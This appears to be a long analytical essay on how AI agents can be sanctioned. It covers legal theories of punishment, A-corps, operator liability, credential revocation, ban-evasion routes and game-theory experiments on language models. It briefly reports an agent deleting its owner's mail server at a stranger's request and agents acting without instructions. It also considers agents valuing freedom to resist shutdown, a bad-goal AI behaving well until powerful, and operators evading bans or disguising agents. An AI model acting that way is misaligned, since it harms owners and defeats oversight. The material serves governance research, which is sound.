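The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed four justifications for punishment: deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation. Hu and colleagues argue that all four fail for AI agents.

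In their view, deterrence fails because an agent with fixed weights cannot carry a fear of punishment from one session to the next. They imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may apologise and promise to reform, but nothing remains once the context resets. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares a scientist with an AI agent that has authority over computing work. Delegating to the scientist is safer because they know that a reckless decision could affect their future. When an autonomous agent makes a bad decision, the response happens around the system and does not reach the process that made the choice.

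Deterrence depends on what a party expects, and a party can expect a penalty without having been punished before. Arbel and colleagues hold that a penalty can influence an agent if it learns of the penalty while working and the penalty would hinder its goal. Suppose an operator tells a new instance to buy as much data as it can with 1,000 dollars, and under the market's terms it could lose 600 of those dollars for cheating. The instance has a reason to deal honestly even if it has never lost a deposit and will remember nothing tomorrow. Only experiments can show whether models act on such reasons. The operator can remember earlier penalties and change the instructions.

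Making agents care about punishment for its own sake could cause other problems. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that an agent built to value its own money could have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and that one built to value its own freedom might resist shutdown. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) also warns that this could create artificial suffering. Giving an agent a budget for an assigned task avoids some of these dangers, because the agent needs the money only to do the task.

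Retribution requires an offender who can suffer and deserves to. Punishing an agent that cannot suffer therefore gives the victim no retribution, however much the victim wants it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2020) found that people wanted to punish automated agents for legal offences but doubted that this would achieve deterrence or retribution. A guilty operator could still deserve punishment. If no human was at fault, perhaps nobody deserves it, but a market can still protect its customers.

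Hu and colleagues write that "one cannot incapacitate a pattern", because an identical copy can replace a deleted one in seconds. This is true if the market deletes copies, but it can instead cancel the account, payment key or other credential that an agent needs to trade. If an operator has 1,000 copies and one credential, deleting 999 copies leaves a working agent, while cancelling the credential stops all 1,000 from trading there. The exclusion ends if the operator can get another credential. On the data market, that took five minutes, so cancelling the first one achieved little. If the market issues only one credential per verified operator, the exclusion can last, although the copies may still do harm elsewhere.

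Hu and colleagues' own alternative depends on this kind of incapacitation. They want automatic systems to restrict, quarantine or terminate an agent that departs from its declared behaviour. That remedy would also fail if a replacement could always resume the same work within seconds.

In their account, rehabilitation fails because agents do not grow morally through experience; people retrain them. That distinction may matter to a judge who wants remorse, but a customer mainly wants the next job done properly. Participants in Lima and colleagues' study thought that AI systems and robots could learn from their mistakes, but the researchers add that legal punishment as it stands does not bring about the necessary reprogramming. The operator or developer has to do the reprogramming, and needs a reason to do it.

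Punishment can also express public disapproval, which is not among the four purposes Hu and colleagues list. *Till I can get my satisfaction* suggests that punishing an AI could deter developers by communicating standards to them, even if it did not deter the AI. Punishing an AI might also encourage people to think that AI has a human-like free will. If the developer was at fault, fining the developer would communicate the same standards more directly.

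### What constraints beforehand can replace

Hu and colleagues propose a "harness" for each agent, made up of configuration binding, continuous monitoring and automatic intervention. Its advantage is greatest when one mistake could do more harm than anyone could repay. For example, a 600-dollar deposit does not make it safe to give an untested agent access to a hospital's records.

They leave open how fine-grained the binding should be. If every edit to the memory counts as a change, an agent that learns from its work will never build up a reputation, but if small edits don't count, an operator can change the agent gradually. They also leave open how monitors can keep up with agents designed to fool them.

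Sanctions are still needed with a harness, because an operator who can save money by switching off the monitor needs a reason to leave it on, such as the threat of a fine or the loss of a licence. Hu and colleagues say that governance should target the operator and the protocol. Their argument is therefore much stronger against scoring and punishing the agent alone than against all sanctions after the fact.

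### Giving an agent something it can lose

Arbel and colleagues agree that AI agents are hard to tell apart, but think the law can solve the problem. They imagine a user in 2030 who asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, some of which probe nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI instances no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that authorised the connection.

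*Thin identity* means tying each action to a human who may have to answer for it, like the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. *Thick identity* means finding a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the AI system that made the choice. Neither kind of identity requires the AI to be conscious.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because no human can review every decision an agent makes. They imagine a law that could punish only Wal-Mart, and not the employee, when an employee committed murder. Managers may have had no warning, and watching every employee constantly would be impractical, but the employee could have prevented the crime by not committing it. Similarly, they argue, an agent may be better placed than its operator to avoid some kinds of harm.

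A sanction works only if it affects something the agent cares about. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. But if each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only the one who acted won't work, because the other can carry on. The law would have to treat them as one agent and punish both. Copies of an AI could resemble either pair of twins, depending on whether each copy's goal is to be the one that completes the task or only for the task to get done.

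#### The A-corp

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to identify themselves publicly, which provides thin identity. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to 100 dollars. Any act using the A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's act, so it could not escape liability by blaming one of the AIs inside it.

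Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge because AIs need computing power and money to achieve almost any goal. If the A-corp harms someone, a court can take those resources. The manager therefore has reason to share control only with AIs that have compatible goals. In one example, one Claude instance is trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport, but not control the travel budget. An A-corp that shares control carelessly will waste its money and fail, so the authors expect those that survive to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

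How much this deters an A-corp depends on how much it owns. Suppose cheating brings in $300, with a 50% chance that a court will take $2,000. An A-corp with $10,000 has an expected loss of $1,000 and good reason not to cheat. One that started with $200 has only $500 to lose, including the stolen money, so its expected loss is $250, which is less than the $300 it gains by cheating.

Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to what they had invested, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could make the owners pay more if they had left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it to hide fraud. But a victim would have to win a case against the owners, much as regulators must prove that a renamed trucking company is a continuation of the old one.

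Two assumptions in the theory look doubtful. The first is that the threat of losing resources will deter AI agents. This threat works best on an AI with long-term goals, but many agents exist only to finish one task, and a court order next year cannot hinder an agent that finishes today. The second is that competition will remove A-corps that do harm. Competition removes those that lose money, and an A-corp that cheats without getting caught may grow faster than an honest rival.

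Owners and AI managers may also want different things. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI spent an A-corp's assets on its own goals, the owner could withdraw the assets and close the A-corp. They suggest that an owner might instead pay successful AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they choose. This would make the threat of confiscation more effective but would create the conflict of interest that Kolt warns about.

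#### Objections they answer

Arbel and colleagues reject the charge that they treat AIs as if they were human, saying that they assume only goal-directed behaviour. A loss of resources can affect which action an AI takes even if the AI feels no fear. This argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves open how consistently real agents pursue goals.

A second objection is that an AI with bad goals might behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that the law can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's property more easily than hidden wealth. Being able to profit legally would also make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that benefit from trade would have reason to help stop a rogue one. They admit that A-corps cannot solve the whole problem, since an AI that expected to overpower the courts would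 have little reason to fear them.

Critics could also object that AIs might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could ban A-corps from critical sectors or limit their size. This assumes that rich A-corps would not gain enough political influence to block these measures.

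They expect that governments would eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public. Customers could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but some may prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the agent at all. Hu and colleagues call the A-corp a "constructive complement" to their own argument because it might create a stable party at the operator level. In their view, it changes who is liable but doesn't give the agent itself a reputation it could lose.

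### Sanctioning the operator

The operator already has several of the features that an A-corp would have to create. It lasts from one job to the next, owns money, profits from the agent's work and can change the agent's configuration. The law also provides a starting point, since the common law of agency binds people to what their agents do within their authority (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

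Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a month, and 1% of them go wrong, each costing a customer 500 dollars, for a total of 5,000 dollars. A check that costs 2 dollars per job would prevent half of that harm, so an operator who has to compensate customers would spend 2,000 dollars to save 2,500. An operator who can lose only a name that is cheap to replace would probably skip the check. Liability can improve the service even if the operator intends no harm and can't predict which jobs will fail.

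*The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that full liability will make operators tightly control their agents and so limit what the agents can do. It recommends starting with operator liability and gradually moving towards insurance and deposits. But tighter control may be desirable in a market where fraud is a concern. An insurer could also charge more for agents with dangerous permissions, though Hu and colleagues point out that insurers do not yet have the data to price these risks.

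#### When the operator could not have known

Liability prevents fewer failures when precautions cost more than the claims they avoid, or when the operator cannot see what needs preventing. If the check in the example cost 4 dollars per job, an operator would spend 4,000 dollars to avoid 2,500 dollars in claims, so paying the claims would be cheaper. The customers would get their money back, but just as many jobs would fail unless the operator used the agent less.

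*Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates other agents, which copy huge amounts of protected material. The request was lawful, and the user may not have expected any of this. A rule that requires intent would not hold the user liable. Strict liability, which applies without fault, would make the user pay for conduct that was hard to foresee, but it could still encourage a general precaution, such as denying the agent permission to create others.

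An agent's owner may also be its victim. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at another person's request, without the owner's knowledge. Fining the owner would have added to the damage. A sanction would have been more useful against the person who made the request or, if the agent could not tell its owner from a stranger, against whoever designed it.

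*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making each party responsible for the risks it is best placed to control. The company that provides an agent would answer for actions outside the agent's authority, and the account holder for malicious instructions. The platform would answer for careless security and for excluding certified agents arbitrarily. This is fairer than holding one party responsible for everything, but a victim has to find out what went wrong before knowing whom to pursue.

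European law will make it easier to pursue the developer when a product is defective. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems, and EU countries have until December 2026 to write it into national law. Producers are liable for defects even if they were not at fault, including defects that arise because the system kept learning after its release. If the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the law presumes that the product was defective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI liability directive. Sanctioning the developer works well when the fault is in the model, since one correction can improve every agent that uses it, but it works poorly when the operator told a sound model to cheat.

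#### Long chains and agents without owners

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents hire other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum", in which a user cannot reasonably check what an agent several steps down the chain is doing. If investigators have an 80% chance of tracing each step, their chance of finding the responsible party over five steps falls to 33%, and the penalty needed to deter a 300-dollar fraud rises to about 915 dollars. Punishing the user at the top would be easier, but that person might take the blame despite having little control. Hu and colleagues, borrowing another researcher's term, call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone".

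*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests "liability firebreaks", which are set points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. The victim then has to trace the harm only as far as the firebreak. But an agent's promise to accept liability can't compensate the victim unless there is money behind it, so an operator, an insurer or a deposit still has to cover the loss.

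Some agents may have no operator to pursue. Hu and colleagues mention agents created by other agents, abandoned agents that are still running, and agents on blockchains that control their own funds. They expect such cases to become more common, but do not estimate how many there are now. If an agent has no owner, there is no owner for a fine to deter, but a market could still refuse any agent that lacks a human sponsor or a deposit.

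An agent without an owner needs somewhere to run and some way to pay for it. Arbel and colleagues compare a model's weights without resources to DNA in a test tube, because the weights can do nothing until someone supplies computing power. The companies that provide the agent's computing and payment services can stop it by cutting it off, even if nobody learns who started it.

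## Revoking an AI agent's access in practice

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices in the company's email, enters payments in the accounting system and places orders through a supplier's website. If the agent starts paying invoices that nobody has approved, the company has to withdraw several kinds of access to stop it, and the supplier has to learn that the agent is no longer authorized to act for the company.

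### How an agent gets access and loses it

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft guide to applying existing security standards to agents, written by engineers from several companies, including Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. It treats an agent much like any other running program. The agent receives its access in stages, and a company can withdraw each part separately.

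| Stage | What the agent gets | How the company withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | One identifier, unique within the company's systems | Disable the identifier, so that it can no longer obtain credentials |
| Credentials | A cryptographic key and a short-lived certificate linking the key to the identifier | Stop renewing the certificate, or cancel it early |
| Permissions | Access tokens that state which agent may do what, and for whom | Cancel the tokens, or issue narrower ones |
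| Operation | Computing power and a connection to a model | Stop the program |

Before issuing a certificate, the company's systems can check the agent's software and where it is running. They can repeat the check at each renewal and refuse to renew if something has changed. Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. They advise against static API keys, which are passwords for software, because these keys often stay valid for a long time and don't show who is using them.

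The order in which a company withdraws an agent's access matters. If the company cancels the agent's tokens but leaves the agent's identifier active, the agent can request new tokens. If it disables the identifier but leaves the program running, the agent may keep using any tokens it already has.

Cancelling one agent's access may also miss a token that someone has copied. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, as Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. A safer kind also requires proof that the user holds a particular cryptographic key. The draft also keeps all credentials away from the language model, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing them.

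### How other services find out

The supplier's website can check whether a token is valid by querying the system that issued it, or by checking the token's signature and expiry date itself. The second method is quicker, but a cancelled token still passes this check until it expires.

Suppose the agent makes 20 payments a minute, of $15 each, and the company disables it just after it gets a new token. If the token lasts an hour and the payment service checks only the expiry time, the agent can still pay out $18,000. With a five-minute token, it can pay out $1,500. The five-minute token limits the damage, but agents have to renew it 12 times as often, and honest agents will stop working sooner if the issuing system breaks down.

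A company can also notify other services directly. The draft recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security notices between organisations. A notice might report that a session has ended or an account is disabled. The recipient should then close the agent's sessions, discard its stored tokens or restrict its permissions. If the notice reached the payment service in ten seconds, the agent could make only about three more payments, worth 45 dollars. But subscribing to these notices is optional, and a service that doesn't subscribe may keep accepting the agent's token until it expires.

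### Unfinished tasks and other agents

Cancelling access doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. If the supplier has accepted an order, it may still deliver the goods and expect payment. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also create errors. If the agent has sent a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid, its replacement may pay the invoice again. The draft requires tamper-evident records of what agents were allowed to do, which would help staff find such cases. The company could also withdraw the agent's permission to spend money first, and let it finish updating the accounts before cancelling the rest of its access.

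Agents that the first agent has started are harder to deal with. Suppose it started three others to handle different suppliers, and each of those started three more. There are now 13 agents. If each obtained its own credentials, disabling the first leaves 12 at work. If their permissions all derive from the first agent's, and services check the whole chain, one cancellation can stop all 13. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual proposal, includes this kind of "cascading revocation". (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, develops many of the internet's technical standards.)

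Cascading revocation can also stop agents that have done nothing wrong. If one of the 12 agents is halfway through an urgent order for medical supplies, someone has to decide whether to let it finish under a new credential.

### When losing access also deters

Deprovisioning an agent primarily incapacitates it, and only within the systems the company controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared environments in which no organisation can act alone. If the agent belongs to the supplier, the company can refuse its requests but can't stop it from dealing with others. The company also can't take back data that the agent has already copied elsewhere.

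The threat of losing access also deters misconduct if the operator expects the loss to be costly. Suppose an agent on a data market can earn its operator 20 dollars a day by trading honestly, or 300 dollars from a single fraud, and the market catches half of all frauds.

| What the market does after a fraud | What the operator loses if caught | Average loss per fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the agent's credential, but issues a new one at once | 0 | 0 |
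| Makes the operator wait 60 days for a new credential | 1,200 dollars | 600 dollars |
| Suspends an operator with 40 such agents for one day | 800 dollars | 400 dollars |

Either of the last two penalties makes the fraud unprofitable on average, as would forfeiting a large enough deposit. The one-day suspension works here because the operator also loses income from its 39 other agents. An operator with only one agent would lose just 20 dollars.

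Requiring a named sponsor, a person who vouches for the agent, can deter misbehavior in a similar way. An employee who would lose the right to sponsor other agents if this one misbehaved has a reason to supervise it. If sponsors face no consequences, naming them only gives investigators someone to contact.

#### Penalties short of removal

A market can also restrict an agent without removing it. Idowu and colleagues divide sanctions on AI agents into three groups. Reward penalties lower the score that a learning agent tries to maximise, or the trust score that others use when choosing agents. Capability sanctions take away particular tools, communication channels or access to shared memory. Participation sanctions limit whom the agent may deal with, or exclude it altogether. All three can become more severe if violations continue or the evidence grows stronger.

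Their best evidence for penalties comes from simulations by Chica and colleagues of competing platforms run by pricing programs that learned by trial and error. With no intervention, the programs reliably kept prices high without explicit agreement. The researchers deducted points from a program's learning signal whenever its price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and large penalties almost eliminated it.

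The result is encouraging for programs that keep learning, because the penalty worked by changing what they learned. Taking a tool away from an agent with fixed weights changes only what the agent can do. The penalty also applied to any above-average price, so a seller who charged more because of unusually high costs would have paid it too. Idowu and colleagues warn that broad penalties can discourage useful cooperation, and that investigators may struggle to determine which agent, or which part of its training, caused collusion.

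### What a ban attaches to

A credential lets a service recognise an agent while its access lasts. To keep out an agent that has misbehaved, the service must also recognise it, or whoever is behind it, when it comes back. Designers have proposed attaching the record of misbehaviour to several things.

| Design | What a ban attaches to | How an operator might get round it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
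| Identifier with an incident history | The identifier | Start the agent under a new one | Proposal |
| On-chain registry, such as ERC-8004 | An entry on a blockchain | Register again, or buy an entry with a good record | In use |
| Non-transferable token | A token that the holder cannot sell | Obtain another token, unless the issuer limits them | Proposal for agents |
| Credential tied to a legal person | A person or company | Use someone else's identity, or form a new company | Identity schemes exist; links to agents are in development |
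| Configuration binding | An agent's software, model and instructions | Change one of them, if the service bans only known offenders | Partial software checks exist; full binding is a proposal |

Alan Chan and colleagues set out the first design in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which proposes giving identifiers to individual instances of AI systems. Anyone dealing with an instance could then look up information such as its safety certifications, its past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions. An incident history is most useful if it also covers related instances, because a new instance would otherwise start with an empty record.

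ERC-8004 is a design for three registries on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The registries cover agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks of the agents' work. Bad feedback can remain visible, and services can refuse an agent because of it. But anyone can register another agent for the price of a transaction, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of working agents. An owner can also sell an entry along with its reputation.

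*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes "soulbound" identities to prevent such sales. An agent's credentials, permissions and history would stay attached to a token that its owner could not transfer. The paper compares this with maritime law, which can hold a ship liable even when its owners are distant or unknown. The comparison is limited because an operator, unlike a shipowner, can copy an agent for free and abandon the original along with its token. Making tokens non-transferable doesn't prevent this, so the issuer also has to ration new tokens or charge for them.

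#### Tying an agent to a person or company

Tying an agent's credential to a legal person makes replacing the agent a much less useful way to evade a ban, because the ban can follow whoever authorised the agent. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for secure logins. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that he wants agents to be able to identify a verified person who authorised them to do particular things within set limits. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, is also working on trust in agents.

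Some of the necessary identity schemes already exist, such as BankID in Sweden and Norway and Singpass in Singapore. EU countries are supposed to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks are to accept it by 2027, though the European Commission doubts that every country will be ready. Several US states offer digital driving licences, but Shikiar says most people don't know what to do with them. A market that relied on any one of these schemes would exclude many honest operators.

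Tying every agent to a person also threatens privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone who asks an agent to book a flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services linked the agent's activities to the same person, they could work out both the condition and the interview plans. A service may only need to know that the agent has permission to buy the ticket.

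#### Tying an agent to its configuration

Credentials are often tied to a configuration by a digital fingerprint of the software or instructions, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. A list of banned fingerprints would therefore be nearly useless, because an operator could add a space to the instructions and regain access. A list of approved fingerprints works better, because any change shuts the agent out until someone has checked the new version.

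But checking every change would be slow, and many changes are harmless. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, suggests reviewing an agent's controls when its operator updates the model, adds a tool, rewrites a prompt or gives the agent more authority, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. This would help in deciding which edits should count as a new configuration, but someone still has to judge how risky each change is.

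Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, combine several designs by linking the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a blockchain. They have measured how much computation the proofs take in a prototype, and simulated how a related reputation system handles groups of dishonest agents. They have not yet measured what the blockchain transactions would cost, or decided how badly an agent must behave before the system punishes it. So far they have tested whether the parts can work, but not whether the whole system would keep out a determined cheat.

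A 2026 survey of internet servers that offer tools to AI agents found that a large share exposed their tools without requiring any credentials. These servers have no credentials to revoke, so they would have to block an agent some other way.

### Standards and company directories

Revoking access is easiest for a company when the agents are its own. Companies already keep directories of employees and their permissions, and can add agents to them. Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID in 2025 to do this in its widely used directory. An agent can have a human sponsor, and an administrator can disable either one agent or every agent created from the same template. Disabling them all helps when the fault is in the template. But these controls only work within the company's own systems, unless outside services accept the company's credentials and respond to its notices.

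Common standards are still at an early stage. The IETF working group on identities for running software has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and is developing it under a new name. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the draft, so the final standard may differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun a series on the subject. In that series, Fisher (2026) argues for strong agent identities in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) discusses design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

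*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes another IETF project, Web Bot Auth, which would let automated visitors prove cryptographically who they are to a website. A site could then refuse one misbehaving agent and continue to serve the rest. A separate IETF project lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, but does not cover enforcement.

At an IETF meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, engineers discussed how to trace what agents do on people's behalf. The agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a future working group should cover. Participants in another session discussed a more basic problem, which is that existing standards do not always make clear whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. As a result, two services could apply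 the same ban differently, one refusing a single instance and the other refusing every customer's copy.

### Blocking all agents or punishing one

Banks have a more immediate problem, because customers are giving agents their usernames and passwords. A bank may not be able to tell whether a person or a program entered a correct password. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents from its platforms, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Daly also names Wells Fargo. One bank executive told Mills that it is hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer authorised an agent's access.

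These measures apply to a whole class of agents, regardless of what any one agent has done. Unnamed sources told Mills that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without their users' instructions. But Morgan Stanley is blocking outside agents even though a spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. eBay's block on some shopping agents was also a decision about which agents to admit, not a penalty for cheating a particular customer.

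A bank can have good reason to exclude a whole class of agents. Suppose one agent in 1,000 causes a loss of 50,000 dollars, and the bank cannot tell which one in advance. The average loss is 50 dollars per agent, so the bank is better off refusing them all unless it gains more than that from serving each one. If it could identify a group in which only one agent in 100,000 caused such a loss, the average would fall to 50 cents, and it could afford to serve that group.

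But when a bank blocks all agents, an individual operator has no reason to improve its own, because the bank would refuse that agent however it behaved. The industry as a whole does have a reason to develop better safeguards, since banks might then lift the block.

Most banks allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see a customer's accounts but not move money. This limits the damage agents can do while still giving them access they could lose. If banks could identify individual agents or their operators, they could withdraw access from those that misused it and give wider permissions to those with good records.

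Customers and banks can't reliably revoke an agent's access when it logs in with the customer's password. The customer has to change the password to cut off the agent, and a bank that locks the account shuts out the customer too. A bank can easily refuse agents that identify themselves, but this gives developers a reason to disguise them, since an agent that passes for the customer may get in.

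## How AI agents respond to being punished or excluded

Cancelling an agent's access stops it whether or not it reacts, but a fine or a temporary suspension protects the next customer only if something changes afterwards. If the data market fines a cheating agent 600 dollars, the fine could change the agent's behavior in three ways.

| Route | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
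| Reading | The agent finds the fine in its instructions or memory and acts on it | Until the record leaves its memory |
| Training | Someone trains the model on results that include the fine | Until further training, and in every copy of the trained model |
| The operator | The operator rewrites the agent's instructions or replaces the agent | Until the operator changes something again |

Most experiments have tested the first route, using language models that play the same games as people, and their results conflict.

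### Choosing a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would join a group with sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave another agent one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. If all seven joined the group with sanctions, a lone free-rider would gain about 15 tokens by contributing nothing, and the other six could take away 18 by spending one token each.

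The instructions gave the agents no goal. Each agent saw its own last five rounds and what the others had done, but all the agents' names changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
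| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models in the last five rows, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others. One of them, o1-mini, gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Its output for one of these decisions gave the reason that nobody in its group could enforce cooperation, so giving nothing would earn it the most. However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, although the figure for the highest setting comes from a single run.

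Every model preferred rewarding to punishing, whereas people mostly punished. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone, so it cannot have cooperated in reaction to being fined, though it may have cooperated because it could be fined. At the medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and kept giving about half its tokens whatever happened there. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which models cooperate than about whether punishing them works.

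### Fines that fail to raise contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a more direct test by comparing the same game with and without punishment. The players were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They played the standard four-player game for ten rounds, with the usual punishment rule that a player spends one token to take three from another. In people, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In the models, it lowered them at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

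Teo's explanation uses a theory that ranks players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player ignores what others might do, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that each model stays at one level throughout a game, and that the level depends on the model's size and the kind of game. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' held steady or rose. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but hardly ever gave less when told that a round was the last. A player that doesn't adjust its thinking during a game would probably not react to a fine either.

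A simpler explanation may be that the agents didn't know they were being punished. None of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions that other players can punish, or states how many punishment points a player has received. The prompts list past contributions and earnings, so an agent would have had to infer from its low earnings that someone had fined it. Agents at three of the six sizes also punished high contributors more than low ones, which gave nobody a reason to contribute.

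The models almost never took revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, where 0 means no relationship. Penalties were anonymous, so an agent could not have targeted the player who had punished it. Teo's software also counted any unreadable answer as a decision not to punish.

Teo then renamed the penalty while keeping its cost and effect the same. If the word "punishment" had made the models cooperate less, a milder word should have increased cooperation. The table shows average contributions in the final round.

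| Model size, in billions of parameters | No penalty | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Harsher words did not lead to lower contributions, and Teo concludes that the models gave less because of the penalty's cost, not its name. The figures don't fit that conclusion well. At three of the four sizes, contributions differed more between names for the penalty than between the "deduction" version, which Teo used for the main results, and no penalty. Either wording matters for some reason other than harshness, or much of the variation is chance. The two-token fall is therefore weak evidence that punishment makes these models less cooperative. The evidence is much stronger that punishment did not produce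 anything like the 12-token rise seen in people.

Newer models have given similar results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared games with and without punishment for nine models. Final contributions were lower with punishment for four of them, in one case by 53% of what players had, which would be more than 10 tokens out of 20. The models that spent the most on punishing also had the largest drops. Two versions of Qwen3 never punished, and their contributions did not change. This pattern suggests that the fines themselves lowered contributions, though models that punish a lot may differ from the others in other ways.

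A language model can respond to punishment as people do. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a game in which a model punished early on. Contributions then rose and stayed higher without further punishment. But the study presents this game as an example of a match with human behaviour, so the game can't show how often such matches occur.

### Managers with the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave the power to punish to one agent, the manager. Five agents played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each per round, and every token put in the pot paid each of them 0.32 tokens. Only the manager could see what each agent had given. Each round, it could spend up to 10 of its own tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards, and each token spent took three tokens from an agent or gave it three. An agent that gave nothing earned 13.6 tokens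 more than if it had given all 20, so the manager needed five tokens to cancel that gain and could do so for two free-riders a round. Unlike the agents in the two previous experiments, these were told to maximise their own earnings.

Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of rounds when groups had neither a manager nor any way to talk, in 95% when they could talk but had no manager, and in 100% when they had both. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager for the increase, but the manager can have added only about five percentage points to the rate with talk alone. Talking also accounts for most of the change in Qwen Plus, which went from 0% to 62% with talk alone, and to between 56% and 76% when one of its own copies was manager.

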